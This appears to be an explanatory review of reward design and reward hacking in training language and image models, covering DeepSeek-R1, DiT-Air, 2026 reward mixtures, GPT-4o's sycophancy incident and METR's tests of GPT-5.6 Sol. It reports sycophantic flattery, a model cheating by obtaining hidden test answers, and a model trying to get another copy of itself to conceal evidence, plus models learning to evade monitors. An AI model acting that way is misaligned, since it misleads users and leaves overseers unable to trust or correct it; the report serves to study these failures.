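DeepSeek's developers built two models on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters. They trained the first, R1-Zero, with GRPO and no worked solutions. Its reward is the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. The accuracy reward checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem against a stored answer, or runs the model's code on test cases. The format reward requires the model to mark its reasoning separately from its answer. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

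The developers say they didn't use learned reward models on reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack such models during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model would take more computation and complicate the process. They don't report a reasoning run with a learned reward model for comparison, so the concern about hacking rests on their experience.

The KL penalty can't have protected R1-Zero much against reward hacking, because its coefficient was only 0.001. The developers also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, after which the penalty no longer counted earlier drift. The run therefore depended on accurate checks. For some code problems, the developers chose test cases that had exposed faults in incorrect submissions.

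R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. For the second model, R1, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. A simple program can compute this reward, which measures one aspect of readability. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the language consistent, while training without it led to more and more language mixing. Mathematics scores held up with the reward, but coding scores fell slightly. The developers kept the reward because people find the result easier to read.

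### Preference models for the last 400 steps

No program can check whether a reply to an open question is helpful, so R1 also needed learned scores. The developers trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. They had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. The helpfulness model therefore predicts DeepSeek-V3's choices, and it predicts people's preferences only to the extent that the two agree. A second model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored safety.

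The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the developers used the preference rewards only in the last 400. They warn that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. As evidence, they show a run in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. The decline shows that training damaged an ability users want, but not that people would have liked the model's ordinary replies less, because Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness.

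The developers tested the model after each stage:

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | Rule-based rewards only | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on a small set of conversational examples | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Rule-based and language rewards | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned again, on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1 |
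| R1 | Rule-based rewards, with preference rewards in the last 400 steps | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the AlpacaEval score by only 5.7 points between Dev1 and Dev2. The final stage raised it by 25.5 points, and the Codeforces rating also rose. The 400 steps of preference rewards therefore did not cause the damage seen in the other run. But the developers introduced general instruction data in the same 400 steps, so the preference rewards may not explain all of the improvement.

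Some of the gain may also reflect a style of judging shared by the reward and the benchmark. The score on ArenaHard, another benchmark with a language-model judge, rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the final stage. The developers had used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect the preference pairs, so the reward and the benchmark were not fully independent. Human votes are better evidence that R1 was a good model. In January 2025, after an adjustment for style, it shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous replies. Because people voted on the finished model's replies, the ranking can't isolate the effect of one reward.

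The developers conclude that reinforcement learning at scale remains an open problem for tasks such as writing, which lack a reliable grader. Software engineering tasks can be checked, but the checks take so long to run that the developers did little reinforcement learning on these tasks. R1 solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

### Apple's early stop

*DiT-Air* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an image generator from Apple whose last training stage used a single learned score. The researchers first fine-tuned the generator on 1,033 hand-picked images. They then trained it to raise its score from the preference model HPSv2 by backpropagating the score's gradient through half of the 50 denoising steps, much as DRaFT does.

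For this stage, Chen and colleagues chose the 2,000 prompts on which the generator scored lowest. With 4,800 steps and batches of 64, each prompt came up about 150 times, which gave the generator many chances to adapt to the score's errors. HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images, so they stopped training early, but they don't explain how they decided when to stop.

| Stage | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | PickScore | Aesthetic score | FID |
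| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 74.2% | 51.7 | 20.7 | 5.62 | 13.0 |
| Hand-picked images | 79.0% | 55.3 | 21.5 | 5.89 | 22.5 |
| HPSv2 reward | 82.9% | 59.5 | 22.1 | 6.21 | 32.2 |

The rise in GenEval is good evidence of real improvement, because object checks played no part in the reward. However, FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) got worse. It measures the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues consider it unreliable after fine-tuning, because the generator has moved away from the style of ordinary images. That is reasonable, and such a move would improve most of the other scores. But FID is the only measure in the table that compares whole sets of images, so only FID could detect a loss of variety. Its rise could reflect a better style, a narrower range of images or both.

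Chen and colleagues also report that this stage reduced structural artifacts. Hong and colleagues found that training Janus-Pro on HPS increased them. Early stopping might explain the difference, but none of the metrics used for *DiT-Air* measures artifacts directly.

### Reward mixtures in 2026

Image developers in 2026 often combine rewards from several graders, though they choose different ones. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) describes using both learned quality scores and verifiable rewards. HPSv2 and UnifiedReward score image quality, alongside a text-rendering reward and the object checks from Flow-GRPO. The main stage of reinforcement learning lasted 500 steps, followed by 100 at a higher resolution to improve the rendering of long text.

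Other developers mostly use one type of reward. *Lance* (2026) describes GRPO training on 20,000 prompts that emphasise lettering, with a text recogniser as the grader. The developers also wanted better composition and a closer match with the prompt. Training on lettering could work against those goals, since it lowered the GenEval score in the run by Wang, Liang and colleagues. *Lance*'s prompts may be more varied, which would reduce this risk.

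*JoyAI-Image* (2026) instead uses learned scores, one for aesthetics and another for agreement with the prompt, along with a KL penalty. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes several reward models trained on separate sets of human preferences, each for a different aspect of an image. The developers report better texture and realism in qualitative evaluations. Several learned scores can cover more aspects of an image than one can, but a policy can still exploit an error that they share.

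The effect of a mixture also depends on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose that lettering rewards and preference scores are uncorrelated within a group of images, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.01 respectively. If the developer adds them, the preference score contributes about 0.1% of the variance and has almost no effect on the GRPO update. Once every image in a group has perfect lettering, only the preference scores differ, and dividing by the standard deviation scales up those differences, however small. The policy then trains on the preference score alone, including its errors.

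Normalising each score separately before adding them prevents the larger one from dominating the smaller. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) cites GDPO, a method of this type. Verma lists GDPO as an idea that failed in his runs on one or a few GPUs.

### Looking for hacks after training

Developers can also check a trained model's failures for reward hacking and then change the reward. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes a recent example. The first stage of training combined a preference score with rewards for following the prompt and meeting its constraints. The developers then examined 205 failures from the best version of the model and found two recurring hacks.

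One fault was the garbled or unrequested text described earlier, such as meaningless writing on a napkin. The other was that the model replaced a requested style with cinematic photorealism. For example, a prompt for a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow produced something closer to a photograph, although the model had drawn the requested style before reinforcement learning. Counting objects can't detect either fault, since the right objects may all be present.

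The developers added a reward against both hacks and trained a second version, which performed about as well overall as the first. They then merged the weights of the two. They also warn that rewarding faithfulness to the prompt can lead the model to hack the reward by inserting extra objects that make a requested concept easier to recognise, which clutters the picture.

An audit like this can reveal faults that recur among the images the developers count as failures. Faults in images that every grader scored highly will go unnoticed unless somebody also samples the apparent successes.

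### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

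OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while the feedback reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the feedback reward has weight w, the flattering reply scores higher when

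0.4 + 0.9w > 0.7 + 0.5w

which is true when w exceeds 0.75. The main reward still prefers the frank reply, but above this weight it no longer decides the outcome.

OpenAI did not establish that user feedback was the cause, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI did not publish the reward weights or a comparison with a model trained without the feedback signal.

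OpenAI's account is stronger evidence about why testing missed the sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It launched the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

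The A/B test was a poor gold-standard measure because it was not independent of the reward. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, and usage patterns. A model trained to earn more approval should do well on such a test even if its advice gets worse. The expert testers provided different information, but it was less precise, and OpenAI gave it less weight.

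This failure differs from the usual error of a learned score because even a reward model that predicted every thumbs-up correctly could have encouraged flattery. People sometimes approve of replies that don't serve them well. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That might help if users later regret advice they liked at first, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval.

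OpenAI's other remedies mostly concern the decision to release a model. It planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

### Cheating in tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

Programmatic checks can fail in released models too. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answers. Its detected cheating rate on METR's standard agent setup was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated.

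The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same attempts by the model. Discarding the cheating attempts produced a very wide interval because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would inflate the estimate. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.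 It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

A checker that looked only at whether the tests passed would reward such cheating during training, which is a plausible origin for the behaviour. METR's evaluation can't confirm this, because it tested a finished model and did not compare training rewards. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Anthropic examined the connection with training more directly in a November 2025 study of reward hacking in production coding environments, and reported that wider misbehaviour followed.

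GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had itself detected and reported incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI also avoided training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since training might have taught it to evade detection. A monitor that influences training is another grader that a model can learn to exploit. METR considers it impossible to rule out learned evasion with ordinary pre-release tests, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
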